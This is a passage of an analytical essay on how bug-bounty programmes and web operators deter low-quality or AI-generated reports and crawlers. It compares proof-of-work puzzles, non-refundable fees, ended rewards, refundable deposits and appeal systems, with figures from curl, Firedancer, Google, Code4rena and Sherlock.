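The scheme worked only in simulation. A year later, Liu acknowledged in *The Economics of Proof-of-Work* (2007) that similar mechanisms, such as making strangers respond to a challenge before their email is delivered, had not reduced spam worldwide. He suggested that too few people had adopted them.

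### Puzzles against AI crawlers

Proof of work has returned as a defence against crawlers, programs that collect web pages in bulk, often to train AI models. Website owners can list the pages they want crawlers to avoid in a file called robots.txt, but crawlers can ignore it. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) found that bots were less likely to follow stricter instructions and that many rarely or never checked the file.

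Some websites use Anubis, a program that gives each new visitor a puzzle like Hashcash's. By default, the visitor's browser must find a hash with 16 leading zero bits, which takes 65,536 tries on average. The browser then receives a pass that lasts a week.

Ormandy (2025), in *Anubis*, concluded that this would cost an AI company running a crawler roughly nothing. He assumed that each of Anubis's 11,508 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub stood for a website using it. The smallest virtual machine that Google offers for free could then solve a week's puzzles for all of those sites in about six minutes.

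This assumes that a crawler needs only one pass per website. NobodyNada, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, replied that crawlers keep switching internet addresses to get around limits on how much each address can download. Anubis ties its pass to an address, so a crawler must solve another puzzle each time it switches. Another commenter had just seen a million requests arrive at one site from more than 500,000 addresses. At Ormandy's speed, solving a puzzle for each address would take far longer than his estimate for a single site, but still only a little over four hours on a free machine.

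Anubis seems to have helped some websites, at least for a while. Brucker (2025), in *More attacks by dump AI-bots*, said that it greatly reduced the load on servers under attack, but he expected crawlers to start solving the puzzles once enough sites used them. Crawlers visiting the code-hosting site Codeberg were already able to do so, according to news that Andy (2025) passed on in *Anubis for Debian Server?* in August 2025. By July 2026, Zakaria's AI assistant could write him a program that got past Anubis. This suggests that much of the early benefit came from stopping crawlers that hadn't been programmed to solve the puzzle, and that any unfamiliar obstacle would have stopped them too.

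Making the puzzle harder mostly hurts people using browsers. At Zakaria's speeds, a 24-bit puzzle takes a browser 34 seconds and a compiled program a third of a second. Another forum commenter, semiquaver, used AI to write an iPhone program that computes over 200 million hashes a second, enough to solve the same puzzle in less than a tenth of a second. Compiled programs are therefore a hundred or more times faster than browsers, even on the same device, while Laurie and Clayton worried about spammers having machines four times faster than everyone else's.

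Zakaria calls the puzzle a regressive tax because it takes longest on weak devices and shuts out text browsers and other software that can't run the code. He estimates that ten million puzzles a day, at two seconds each, would waste about 230 years of human time each year. Anubis's developer wrote in *I hate compilers* (2026) that administrators would soon be able to choose other kinds of puzzle, and hoped the new code would run better on cheap hardware.

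As with email, the alternatives to proof of work involve knowing more about the visitor. According to *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026), Anubis's documentation says that proof of work should supplement stronger methods. One of these is fingerprinting, which identifies software by technical details of its connection and behaviour. In *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, Rescorla and Barnes (2026) propose letting websites recognise bots they welcome and limit their requests without learning who sent each one.

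### What this means for ratings and reports

A puzzle limits how much each machine can send. It requires the same computation regardless of whether the sender has checked the message or means well. Limiting volume suits a web server, where the problem is usually the number of requests. But a developer collecting feedback mainly needs to protect reviewers' time and the quality of its data, and a single bad submission can harm either.

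Suppose a bug bounty requires a 60-second puzzle with each report. A speculator who sends 1,000 reports needs about 17 hours of computer time, which costs about 70 cents at Laurie and Clayton's price of $1 a day. If each report takes four hours to check, reviewers will spend 4,000 hours on them.

A puzzle that cost as much as the $98 fee calculated earlier for a typical programme would keep a $1-a-day computer busy for 98 days. An honest researcher with one laptop would wait more than three months to report a flaw, while a speculator could rent 98 computers and split the work between them. The speculator might instead be able to use one of the $5,000 cryptocurrency-mining machines that semiquaver mentions, which compute 200 trillion hashes a second. If someone could adapt one to the puzzle, it would do the work of an ordinary program running for 98 days in about two seconds.

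Puzzles make more sense for a rating form that anyone can use without an account. A 60-second puzzle would limit each machine to 1,440 ratings a day, which would hinder a script written to submit 100,000. The puzzle could also run in the background while people read the two answers, so a careful rater who takes two minutes wouldn't notice it. Someone who clicks after five seconds would have to wait another 55, but could do something else in the meantime and would not have read the answers any more carefully. An attacker who needed only a few hundred ratings to skew the data could submit them from one computer in an afternoon.

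## Non-refundable fees and smaller rewards

Some bug bounties have begun to charge a monetary fee, which doesn't favour people with faster computers as a puzzle does. Others have started paying less, or nothing, for valid reports. Both changes mean a report needs a higher chance of acceptance to be worth sending, but they deter different people.

### The Ethereum and Firedancer burns

The clearest examples of fees come from cryptocurrency projects. The Ethereum Foundation pays for reports of flaws in the software of Ethereum, a network of computers that keeps a shared record of payments and runs programs. Before contributors can submit a report, they must burn some ether, the network's currency. Burning coins means destroying them, usually by sending them to an address from which nobody can spend them. Contributors have a limited time to make this payment, which unlocks the submission form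 and is non-refundable. If a report is out of scope or lacks a proof of concept, the Foundation discards it without replying.

The burn was in place by May 2026. An older form, the Ethereum Foundation's *Ethereum Bug Bounty Submission*, had no payment step. The Ethereum Foundation calls the burn small in its instructions for AI agents that help people with reports, but gives no figure. The rewards are large by comparison, at up to $2,000 for a low-severity flaw, $10,000 for medium, $50,000 for high and $1 million for critical. The foundation quadrupled the top reward in March, according to BitcoinWorld's *Ethereum Foundation Bug Bounty Skyrockets to $1 Million in Unprecedented Security Move* (2026).

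More is public about Firedancer, a program that processes transactions on another network, Solana. In October 2026 its developer, Jump Crypto, began charging 1 SOL (about $100) per flaw report, as 吳 (2026) reports in *AI垃圾訊息攪局 Jump Crypto對Firedancer漏洞報告開徵1 SOL提報費*. Jump Crypto burns this fee too, and contributors lose it even if their report is a duplicate, which they usually can't know in advance.

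Jump Crypto introduced the fee after a month-long spring contest with $1 million in prizes. The 162 participants sent 809 reports, about five each, which contained 127 distinct security problems. Nearly half of the valid reports were duplicates, so there must have been roughly 250 valid reports, about 30% of the total. The backlog peaked at 299 reports waiting for review. Contestants already had to prove their identity and supply a runnable proof of concept, according to Immunefi's *Audit Comp* (2026), but these requirements did not prevent the backlog.

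A $100 fee would not have made the contest unattractive. If the contest paid out all its prize money, the average report earned about $1,236, and the fee would have taken 8% of that. It would have served its purpose by deterring people who expected to earn much less than the average from each report.

Duplicate reports would not have changed this much. About half of the valid reports in the contest were the first to describe their flaw. Suppose a researcher is certain that her flaw is real, has a 50% chance of being first, and earns $5,000 only if she is. After paying the $100 fee, she still gains $2,400 on average, before counting her effort. The risk that someone else reported the flaw first lowers her expected earnings by $2,500, which is 25 times the fee.

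Like Cohen's $100 deposit, a flat fee deters people less as the reward grows. For a $1 million reward, a $100 fee raises the break-even chance of success to only 0.01%. A flat fee therefore encourages speculators to aim for the largest rewards, where reports are the riskiest for reviewers to dismiss quickly. A programme could instead charge 1% of the claimed reward, but someone who found a critical flaw in Ethereum would then have to pay $10,000 to report it.

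At the same time, Jump Crypto also limited reports to 3,000 characters, doubled its rewards until 20 November, and tripled them for flaws related to Solana's new voting system, with a maximum of $300,000. For a standard reward of $5,000, the fee alone would raise the chance of acceptance a speculator needs to break even from 0.04% to about 2%, and doubling the reward lowers it to about 1%. An expert with an 80% chance of acceptance pays $100 more than before but expects $4,000 more in return, so the combination is much better for her than a refundable deposit.

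Neither the Ethereum Foundation's programme pages nor 吳's report gives figures from after a burn began. A before-and-after comparison at Firedancer would be hard to interpret because the fee was introduced at the same time as the bigger rewards and the length limit. Reports from December onwards should be easier to compare with earlier ones, although some researchers probably hurried to submit before the bonus ended.

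### Who should get the money

A programme that keeps its fees makes money from bad reports. A $100 fee on each of the contest's 809 reports would have brought in $80,900. Cohen suggests that scam bounty programmes could advertise large rewards, collect fees and reject every report. Even an honest programme might set its fee too high, as the monopolist does in Loder and colleagues' model.

Burning removes both temptations, since the programme gains almost nothing from the fee except a shorter queue. Destroying coins makes the remaining ones slightly more valuable, but everyone who holds the currency shares that gain, so the programme's part is tiny. Anyone can check that the fee was burned by looking up the payment in the network's public record. But burning doesn't remove the temptation to reject valid reports to save the bounty, which is usually worth far more than the fee.

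It also wastes money that could have paid for reviewing. At $75 an hour, $80,900 would pay for 1,079 hours of reviewing, a third of the time needed for 809 reports at four hours each. One of Cohen's readers suggests giving forfeited deposits to charity instead. This would put the money to use without giving the programme a reason to collect more of it, as long as the programme has no connection with the charity.

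The organisers of IJCAI-ECAI 2026, a large AI conference, set a fee of $100 for each paper and said the proceeds would support reviewers. They waived the fee for any paper whose authors had no other paper under submission. A group that submits ten papers pays $1,000. The fee is trivial compared with months of careful research, but not compared with the cost of having a language model write a paper.

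Academic authors can't easily get around this rule, because they want their real names on their papers. A bug bounty that waived the fee for first reports would encourage people to open a new account for every report, unless it also checked their identities. The Ethereum Foundation accepts anonymous reports and asks for proof of identity only before paying a reward, so it could not enforce such a rule when a report arrives.

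### Why curl doesn't charge

Stenberg considered charging people who report flaws in curl but decided against it. He argues that collecting money from people worldwide is complicated, that disputes and refunds create extra work, and that a charge would deter some people who have found real flaws.

International payments are an obstacle for a small project, but cryptocurrency projects mostly avoid it. The Ethereum Foundation pays its bounties in cryptocurrency, so anyone hoping to collect one already needs a digital wallet. Paying the fee is easier than receiving the reward, since the Foundation can't pay people in sanctioned countries such as Iran. A platform like HackerOne could also collect fees for all of its clients. Payment difficulty is therefore a better argument against curl running its own fee system than against fees in general.

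Refundable fees cause more disputes than non-refundable ones. If a programme returns the money only for valid reports, a contributor whose report is rejected also has the fee to argue about. Burning the fee avoids this, because the contributor loses the money whatever the reviewers decide. A burn also can't be reversed, whereas people who pay by card can ask their bank for the money back.

But a burn can't prevent arguments about the bounty itself. Zcash's programme had one even though it charged no fee. In the forum thread *Closing the ZCG Vulnerability Bounty Program*, a researcher with several accepted findings complained that the software's maintainers had downgraded one of them using criteria introduced after the report arrived. The bounty's website promised a review by several organisations, but a maintainer replied that, to the best of his knowledge, no independent review panel existed.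 A $100 submission fee would presumably have made the researcher angrier.

Duplicates are especially likely to cause suspicion, because only the programme knows what it has already received. Immunefi's rules for an earlier Firedancer bounty required the team to treat a report as valid unless it could prove that the flaw was already known. A fee on duplicates makes such proof more important, because the contributor loses the fee as well as receiving no reward.

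Stenberg's worry about losing good reporters is the hardest to answer, and it is serious for a project like curl. Some people find curl's flaws while doing other work and gain little by reporting them. Many of the reports the project receives describe ordinary bugs, which would never have earned a bounty. A $100 fee could easily stop most of these reports. The fee would matter much less to researchers like those in the Firedancer contest, who were competing for large prizes.

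### Ending the reward instead

Stenberg announced in January 2026 that curl's bounty would end, and it closed on 1 February. This raises the same threshold that a fee does. A fee adds the same number of percentage points to everyone's threshold, while a smaller reward multiplies each person's threshold by the same factor.

This table uses the $2 speculator and the $600 expert from earlier, and assumes that both care only about the money.

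| Lowest acceptance chance worth submitting | $1,000 reward | $1,000 reward, $98 fee | $20 reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speculator ($2 of effort) | 0.2% | 10% | 10% |
| Expert ($600 of effort) | 60% | 69.8% | Never |

The $98 fee and the reduced reward have the same effect on the speculator. The expert will still take part under the fee if her chances are good, but under the reduced reward she won't do $600 worth of work to earn $20. On these assumptions, a fee is clearly the better filter.

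Ending the reward makes more sense if the best contributors aren't motivated by money. Some people enjoy the work or depend on the software, and they will report flaws even if nobody pays them. Others want public credit, which curl can give without paying. If credit for a real vulnerability is worth $50 to someone who spends $2 on a report, that person needs at least a 4% chance of acceptance to break even. So ending the reward mainly removes speculators with very poor chances and experts who live on bounties.

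It is also free and easy to administer. The project needs no payment system, and it no longer has to argue about which reports deserve money.

The table is a rough reconstruction of what happened next, based on Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos*, with the number of reports in 2025 set to 100.

| Period | Reports | Confirmed rate | Confirmed vulnerabilities | Other reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Under 50 | About 15% | Up to 7 | About 42 |
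| 2025 | 100 | Under 5% | Under 5 | Over 95 |
| Spring 2026, no reward | About 200 | 15–16% | About 31 | About 169 |

In 2025 the team had at least twice as many reports to read as in 2024, and probably found fewer vulnerabilities in them.

Despite the recovery in 2026, the number of reports without a vulnerability rose from about 95 to about 169. Many of these were still useful because they described ordinary bugs. Stenberg says that 43% of the year's reports were ordinary bugs. If the same share applied in spring, about 86 reports described ordinary bugs and about 83 described neither a bug nor a vulnerability. That is slightly fewer than the 95 or so unconfirmed reports of 2025, some of which must also have described ordinary bugs. The mix of reports was therefore much better after the reward ended, but the number of worthless ones may not have fallen much.

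### Reward, models or platform

Better AI models are a much more likely cause of the rise in yield. The end of the bounty can't explain it, because removing a reward doesn't give anyone a new reason to look for flaws or make them better at finding them. Stenberg says that almost every report now shows signs of AI, including duplicates more detailed than people would write by hand, and that most are very good. In a quick poll he calls unscientific, he heard of the same trend from 27 other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel. These projects are unlikely to have all changed their rewards at the same time. The share of Microsoft's reports with nothing to fix also fell sharply, although Microsoft still pays bounties.

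The new tools seem to be uncovering long-standing flaws. Stenberg argues in *Approaching zero bugs?* (2026) that if tools were close to finding everything, the vulnerabilities they reported would soon all be recent. In curl, neither the average age of reported flaws nor the rate of bug fixes has started to fall. Plenty of flaws therefore remain to be found, and the higher yield could continue for some time.

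Better models don't fully explain why the slop disappeared, however. Google's open-source programme still offered money, and Markovic quotes Google as saying in October 2026 that the "vast majority" of the automated submissions it received were invalid. About 70% of the reports in Firedancer's contest were also invalid, and it ran in April and May, just after curl's reports had improved. People kept sending bad reports where there was money to win, even though they could have used the same models to check them.

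The change of platform is the least convincing explanation. When curl ended its bounty, it also moved its reports from HackerOne to the code-sharing site GitHub. It found GitHub unsatisfactory and returned to HackerOne in March, and Stenberg dates the improvement from that return. But curl had received the slop through HackerOne in 2025, so the platform alone can't explain the improvement. The weeks away might have helped by breaking the habits of people who submitted automatically, though without a reward they would have had little reason to come back anyway.

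The most likely explanation is that better models helped people find the extra vulnerabilities, while ending the bounty kept out many people who would have used the same models carelessly. This explanation rests on comparing projects that differ in many other ways. The evidence would be stronger if a similar project had kept its bounty and counted its reports over the same months.

### Closures at Zcash, TYPO3 and Google

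Other programmes have since stopped paying for reports or stopped accepting them. The committee that ran Zcash's bounty cited curl's experience as a reason for closing it. In its announcement, the committee said the programme had helped find and fix important flaws but was attracting more and more duplicate and speculative reports, and that it could no longer fund a "disclosure lottery". The committee still accepts reports, and it is funding professional audits and AI tools to find flaws before outsiders do.

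One forum member replied that goodwill would not be enough, because people who find a flaw and get no reward may exploit it or sell it to someone who will. This is a bigger risk for Zcash than for curl. A flaw in a cryptocurrency can let the finder steal a large sum directly, so the reward for reporting it has to compete with that sum.

In May 2026, TYPO3, an open-source system for managing websites, stopped paying for reports of flaws in extensions written by other developers but kept the bounty for its core software. In September it ended the whole programme. It had spent its budget for the year, and its security team was struggling with a growing number of reports, many about minor flaws and some duplicates.

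Only valid reports use up a reward budget, so a fee based on the chance of acceptance would have helped TYPO3 less than Google. People who had found real but minor flaws would have paid the fee and collected their rewards. Paying only for serious flaws might have worked better, though the security team would still have had to read each report to judge how serious the flaw was. TYPO3 still accepts reports and credits the people who send them.

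Google's freeze goes further, because its open-source programme no longer accepts reports of product vulnerabilities, even from people who don't want a reward. Markovic notes that researchers can still use other Google programmes, including one that pays for security improvements to open-source projects. Someone who would have reported a flaw can submit a fix instead. Google has promised an update in early 2027.

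The cryptocurrency project Decred (2026) also stopped taking reports in May and said it would not resume until it had found some protection against spam. It reopened in July with a refundable deposit, which it announced in *Bounty Program Resumes* (2026).

| Programme | Main complaint | What it stopped | What contributors can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| curl | Invalid reports | Rewards | Report flaws |
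| Zcash | Speculative and duplicate reports | Rewards | Report flaws |
| TYPO3 | Too many reports, budget spent | Rewards | Report flaws for credit |
| Google open source | Invalid automated reports | Product vulnerability reports | Use other Google programmes |
| Decred | Speculative and AI-generated reports | All bounty reports, for two months | Report flaws with a deposit |

### What higher pay attracted

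The best evidence of what bounty programmes lose by paying less comes from Google's main programme, which raised its rewards in July 2024 after barely changing them since 2013. The maximum for flaws in its most important systems, known as Tier 0, rose from $31,337 to $101,010, while the maximum for the least important tier stayed the same. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) compared the 18 months before the change with the six months after it, using 957 confirmed vulnerabilities from 487 researchers, with duplicates removed. It also used two Google programmes whose rewards had not changed as a comparison.

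Google received reports of about 13 more vulnerabilities a month after the increase, or roughly 37% more. The gains were largest among the most valuable reports. Google's reviewers label exceptionally good reports "high merit".

| | Per month before | Per month after | Average payment before | Average payment after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High or critical severity | 9.9 | 15.3 | $2,292 | $7,558 |
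| High merit | 1.5 | 4.7 | $5,064 | $13,017 |

The two comparison programmes showed no significant change. Wang and colleagues also tested for a sudden jump in July 2024, which would be stronger evidence that the rewards were responsible. They found a jump of about 2.3 a month in Tier 0 flaws, but the jump in the overall number was too uncertain to distinguish from chance. Finding a flaw can take months, so a gradual response would not be surprising.

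Google's monthly spending on severe flaws rose from about $22,600 to $115,900, and it received 5.45 more of them a month. If the higher rewards caused the whole increase, each additional flaw cost about $17,100, more than twice the average payment, because Google also paid more for flaws it would have received anyway. By the same arithmetic, returning to the old rewards would save about $17,100 for each severe flaw no longer reported, which is not worthwhile if a breach would cost more.

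The number of new researchers joining each month hardly changed, but a small group of newcomers was unusually productive, and established researchers reported more of the high-value flaws. Wang and colleagues suggest there are two kinds of contributor. Professionals earn much of their living from bounties and go where the pay is best. Incidental researchers come across flaws while using a product or look for them as a hobby. They need to be paid enough to make writing a report worthwhile, but paying them more than that has little effect.

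Smaller rewards should therefore drive away professionals first, and the program would lose the high-value flaws they find. A fee should most deter incidental researchers, who may not think a single chance discovery is worth paying $100 to report. Cutting rewards is therefore riskier for an AI developer that wants skilled people to spend weeks attacking a model, while charging a fee is riskier for one that relies on ordinary users to point out bad answers.

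The study counted only confirmed vulnerabilities, so it can't show whether higher rewards also attract more bad reports. Wang and colleagues mention that most reports to Google didn't lead to a confirmed vulnerability. They ended their main study in 2024 to avoid the effects of AI tools, so a similar increase in rewards today might attract far more speculators. One of their comparison programmes was the open-source programme that Google froze in 2026. Its rewards stayed much the same from 2022 until at least the end of the study, which suggests that a programme can be flooded with reports without raising its rewards.

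### Payment and goodwill

The threshold formula adds money and goodwill as separate amounts. Experiments by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini suggest that paying someone can reduce their goodwill. In *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000), they gave students a fixed sum to take a 50-question test. Students who received nothing more got about 28 questions right on average. Those who also received a tenth of a shekel (a few cents) per correct answer averaged only 23, while those who received one shekel per correct answer averaged about 35.

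In a second experiment, which is closer to volunteer feedback, pairs of school pupils collected charity donations door to door. Unpaid pupils collected an average of 239 shekels. Those promised 1% of the total, paid from other funds, collected 154, and those promised 10% collected 219. Even the larger payment did not quite make up for the loss of goodwill.

If bug reporters behave similarly, cutting a $1,000 bounty to $20 could be worse than ending it. Professionals would leave because of the low pay, and volunteers might start to see their work as a badly paid job. That would support curl's decision to pay nothing rather than reduce payments gradually. A developer whose users now rate answers for free should also be careful about offering them a cent per rating. But the experiments measured how hard people worked after agreeing to take part, not whether they submitted careless or dishonest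 work.

Charging people can have a similar effect. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Israel, six of which introduced a fine of 10 shekels for parents who were more than ten minutes late to collect their children. The number of late parents at those six centres roughly doubled. Gneezy and Rustichini argue that parents had felt bad about keeping the staff waiting, but after the fine they saw the extra time as something they could buy.

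A fee for flaw reports might likewise make people feel entitled to a reviewer's time. Someone who hesitates to bother volunteers with a doubtful report may hesitate less after paying $100. The number of reports would probably still fall, because some people would find $100 too much and the fee is far larger, relative to the service, than the day-care fine was. A charge of a few cents per rating is riskier, because it could remove people's reluctance to send careless work without costing enough to stop them. Dropping the charge might not undo the damage. When the day-care centres abolished the fine after about three months, parents kept arriving late as often as they had while it was in force.

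## Refundable deposits

Like a fee, a deposit discourages people from sending reports that will probably fail, but it costs them less if their reports succeed. However, somebody has to decide who gets the money back. Code4rena and Sherlock, two bug bounty platforms for cryptocurrency projects, have both required deposits but handled this decision differently.

### Payment, verdict and refund

Code4rena asked for $25 with each report. According to Code4rena's *Bounties*, the procedure was as follows:

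1. The researcher connected a digital wallet containing at least 25 USDC, a cryptocurrency designed to be worth one dollar, and enough ether to cover the network's transaction charge. Paying the deposit submitted the report, which the researcher could not edit afterwards.
2. The project whose software was at issue reviewed the report and gave a written verdict. If it did not reply within 14 days, Code4rena closed the report.
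3. Code4rena returned the deposit if the verdict was "valid" or "won't fix", which usually means that the problem is real but the project has chosen to live with it. Researchers lost the deposit if the report was invalid or spam.
4. A researcher who disagreed could appeal. With the project's permission, Code4rena would then appoint one or more judges, whose decision was final.

These terms have no rule for duplicates, or for the deposit on a report that Code4rena closed because the project never answered.

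Sherlock's deposit was $250, ten times Code4rena's $25. In a pitch to a project called Superfluid, Sherlock said the deposit was required for every submission and would filter out low-quality reports and pay the auditors who checked the rest. Sherlock was selling a service and gave no figures on how well the filter worked. At $75 an hour, $250 pays for three hours and twenty minutes of review, while $25 pays for twenty minutes. Sherlock's auditors propose a verdict, and the client makes the final decision.

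Sherlock's *Platform Rules* deny a refund of the deposit if the bug was already public or had come up in a previous audit. That seems fair, because a researcher can check for both before submitting. But nobody outside the programme can look up a private report. Under Sherlock's *Criteria for Bug Bounty reports validity*, only the earliest report of a flaw earns a reward, and reports with the same root cause count as duplicates, even if they concern different parts of the code. The ban on refunds covers only public and previously audited bugs, which suggests that a researcher who duplicates a private report can get the deposit back.

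Whether duplicate reports forfeit their deposits matters a great deal to honest researchers. Nearly half of the valid reports in the Firedancer contest were duplicates, so losing a $250 deposit on each duplicate would have cost researchers an average of close to $125 per valid report.

| Outcome | Code4rena ($25) | Sherlock ($250) |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | Returned | Returned |
| Real, but the project won't fix it | Returned | Kept if an earlier audit reported it; design decisions count as invalid |
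| Already public | No separate rule | Kept |
| Duplicate of a private report | No separate rule | No reward, but a refund seems possible |
| Invalid or spam | Kept | Kept |

Code4rena announced in May 2026 that it was closing (ThreatCluster, *Immunefi takes over Code4rena's bug bounty clients amid shutdown*, 2026). It planned to stop its service by the end of June (bitbank, *Web3監査大手Code4rena、サービス終了発表*), and another platform, Immunefi, agreed to take on its bounty clients. The announcement came during a slump in decentralised finance, the industry Code4rena served, so the closure is not evidence that the deposit failed.

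Sherlock was still running its programme in December 2026, when it advertised live bounties and said that most required a deposit, with the amount given in each listing.

### Cohen's $100 proposal

Cohen proposed his $100 deposit, refundable to anyone who was at all earnest, after his company had spent a lot of engineering time on worthless reports. The bounty platforms filtered out many of these reports but forwarded those they lacked the expertise to judge. He expected the idea to upset people, because bug bounties have traditionally been free to enter, and said he was proposing it publicly so that others could blame him when they suggested it.

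One problem is that the people Cohen wants to deter may also be earnest. He supposes that most of the bogus reports come from people who train models to find bugs and filter the results before submitting them. If so, a reviewer who looked for signs of effort would find plenty in those reports.

How often a programme must keep deposits to deter speculators depends on the reward. Suppose a speculator spends $2 on a report that has a 1% chance of earning $1,000. He expects to make $8, so a $100 deposit will deter him if the programme keeps it after more than about 8% of rejections. The programme can therefore refund most rejected contributors who seem earnest. But if the reward is $10,000, he expects to make $98, and the programme would have to keep the deposit after about 99% of rejections.

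Cohen concedes that people may argue too much about what counts as earnest. If they do, he would call the payment a fee and let the programme refund it at its discretion, which he thinks is legal as long as the terms are clear. This might shorten the arguments. However, a contributor who can't predict whether the programme will refund the money has to assume it won't, so the deposit deters experts as a fee would.

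Someone running the kind of scam programme Cohen warns about could fill a fake project with security holes to attract reports. With a $100 deposit on each, 200 reports would bring in $20,000.

Stenberg considered a refundable charge for reports to curl in July 2025. He wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* that it would probably slow the bad reports significantly, but seemed hostile for a project that tries to be as open as possible. Neither curl nor HackerOne had a system for collecting and returning the money.

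### When the recipient is the judge

In the attention bond that Loder and colleagues proposed for email, the reader sets the amount and decides whether to keep the money, with no outside judge. She can also add the sender to a list of people who no longer need a bond.

Loder and colleagues claim that a refundable bond can do better than a perfect filter, meaning one that costs nothing to run, blocks every message the reader wouldn't want and never blocks one she would. Such a filter serves only the reader's interests, so it would block a message that is worth 9 cents to the sender but wastes 4 cents' worth of the reader's time. With a bond, the sender could pay her 5 cents to read it, and both would be better off.

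This example uses the simplest version of the model, in which the reader always keeps the bond. Messages are worth between 0 and 10 cents to their senders, and between −9 cents and 1 cent to the reader after subtracting the cost of her time. Every combination is equally likely, and sending is free. The gains are averages, in cents per message that someone would like to send.

| | Messages delivered | Reader's gain | Senders' gain | Total |
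|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free entry | 100% | −4.00 | 5.00 | 1.00 |
| Perfect filter | 10% | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 4-cent bond | 60% | 0.00 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| 7-cent bond | 30% | 0.90 | 0.45 | 1.35 |

The 4-cent bond gives the highest total, but the reader would choose the 7-cent bond for herself. Both do much better than the perfect filter.

The result depends on senders gaining enough to compensate the reader. If messages were worth at most 2 cents to senders, no bond they were willing to pay would cover the 4 cents an average message costs her. She would do best to refuse all messages from strangers, whereas a perfect filter would still deliver the 10% worth reading.

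Bug bounties also lack the kind of message that gives the bond its advantage over a perfect filter. An advertiser benefits when someone reads an unwanted advertisement, but the sender of an invalid flaw report gains almost nothing from having it read, unless the reviewer pays for it by mistake. A perfect filter would therefore block invalid reports without losing anything of value. No such filter exists, so the bond is still useful. It gives the sender, who knows more about the report than the reviewer does, a reason to judge it before submitting it.

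In the example, the reader keeps every bond, so it is a fee paid to her. Refunds become useful when she can tell after reading which senders were welcome, because she can then charge unwelcome senders more on average. But in Loder and colleagues' model, a selfish reader will charge welcome senders more if they stand to gain enough more than unwelcome ones. She might keep a long-lost friend's bond more often than a telemarketer's because the friend is willing to pay more to reach her.

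Loder and colleagues give several reasons why a reader might return the money anyway. A refund shows the sender that she wants to stay in touch. It also gives her a good reputation, which attracts senders who otherwise wouldn't take the risk, and she may be competing with other readers for their messages. People who write to each other regularly save themselves trouble by dropping the bonds.

A bounty programme that depends on a few productive researchers has reason to treat them well, but less reason to be fair to someone who will only ever send one report. The programme's reputation can protect that person only if other researchers find out how it behaved, and Sherlock forbids researchers to discuss any aspect of a reported vulnerability without the client's consent.

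John Levine criticised the proposal in *Attention Bonds* (2008), a post on his blog Internet and e-mail policy and practice. He expected criminals to trick people into emailing them and then keep the bonds, a scheme much like Cohen's fake bounty programmes. He thought others might set up fake banks that would confirm a bond but never pay it.

Levine also doubted that any payment system could handle the volume. PayPal was handling about 500,000 payments a day, and he estimated that email would need roughly a thousand times as many, even if only one message in a hundred involved a bond. Volume is not a problem for bug bounties, since even Microsoft receives only about 10,000 reports a month. His stronger argument is that a bond system needs a reliable way to identify senders, and once that exists, a reputation system can deal with spam more directly.

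### What wrong verdicts cost

Even honest reviewers sometimes reject valid reports. If they reject 10% of them, a $250 deposit costs an honest contributor an average of $25 per valid report. Someone who sends twenty valid reports a year will lose about two deposits, or $500. If each report should have earned $1,000, she will also lose $2,000 in rewards, but she would lose those rewards even without a deposit.

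Contributors are rarely certain they are right, so they also risk losing deposits on reports that really are invalid. The expert from earlier spends $600 worth of time on a report with an 80% chance of being valid, and the speculator spends $2 on one with a 30% chance. In this example, the reward is $1,000, the deposit is $250, and reviewers reject every invalid report.

| Valid reports wrongly rejected | Deposit lost per valid report | Expert's expected gain | Speculator's expected gain |
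|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $150 | $123 |
| 10% | $25 | $50 | $86 |
| 20% | $50 | −$50 | $48 |
| 30% | $75 | −$150 | $11 |

With a deposit, the expert gives up once reviewers reject more than 15% of valid reports. Without one, she would carry on until they rejected 25%. The speculator stays until they reject about 33%, because he puts so little into each report. So a deposit that favours the expert when verdicts are accurate can drive her away and keep the speculator when verdicts are inaccurate.

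Verdicts are likely to get worse if the programme that judges reports also keeps the forfeited deposits. Suppose a programme receives 100 valid reports a year and rejects 10 by honest mistake. If it starts settling doubtful cases in its own favour and rejects 30, honest contributors lose an average of $75 in deposits per valid report instead of $25. The programme collects another $5,000 in deposits and avoids paying $20,000 in rewards. It might also quietly fix the flaws it refused to pay for. The unpaid rewards are the larger incentive to cheat, but the deposits add to it and increase the risk for honest contributors.

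Sherlock's incentives are more mixed. According to its *Post-Launch Bounty*, clients whose code Sherlock has audited pay it an extra 10% of each reward. So if Sherlock keeps forfeited deposits, it earns $250 by rejecting a report but only $100 by accepting one with a $1,000 reward. Accepting earns it more once the reward exceeds $2,500. Sherlock therefore has a reason to be too strict about minor flaws and too lenient about serious ones, while the client, which pays the rewards, would rather reject both.

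### Charities, escrow and appeals

One of Cohen's readers suggests sending forfeited deposits to charity. In the example above, this would take away only the $5,000 in deposits, and the programme would still keep the $20,000 in unpaid rewards. Loder and colleagues credit an anonymous reviewer with a similar idea for email, which would stop recipients from calling a welcome message spam to keep the bond.

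Escrow, in which a third party holds the money until the outcome is clear, is a better defence against fake programmes. Immunefi lets projects lock their rewards in a digital vault, so researchers can see that the money exists. Clifford Chance's *LCAM launches Blockchain Expedited Arbitration Rules* (2025) describes the vault as an account from which the company or, possibly, an arbitrator can release the money. If only the company can release it, a fraudulent company can still reject every report and take its money back later.

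An arbitrator with that power would make Cohen's scam very risky. Researchers would file valid reports on the fake project's security holes, and the arbitrator could pay for them out of the locked money. The London Chamber of Arbitration and Mediation has written rules for quick, cheap hearings of disputes between researchers and software owners, but the law firm Clifford Chance found it unclear how the rules were meant to work with Immunefi's platform.

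Sherlock's *Dispute Resolution* describes a more developed system of appeals. A Sherlock employee gives the first ruling. Sherlock admits that this person may be biased, because the platform earns money when a client pays for a bug. Either side can then pay $1,000 to take the case to a seven-member committee, which has a week to decide. A further appeal costs about $15,000 more and goes to the UMA Optimistic Oracle, an outside system that the betting site Polymarket also uses to settle disputes.

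Nobody would pay a $1,000 appeal charge just to recover a $250 deposit. If the charge is non-refundable, a researcher who is also claiming a $5,000 reward should appeal only if she has more than about a 19% chance of winning. The charge discourages hopeless appeals, but it also prevents the system from correcting mistakes about small rewards.

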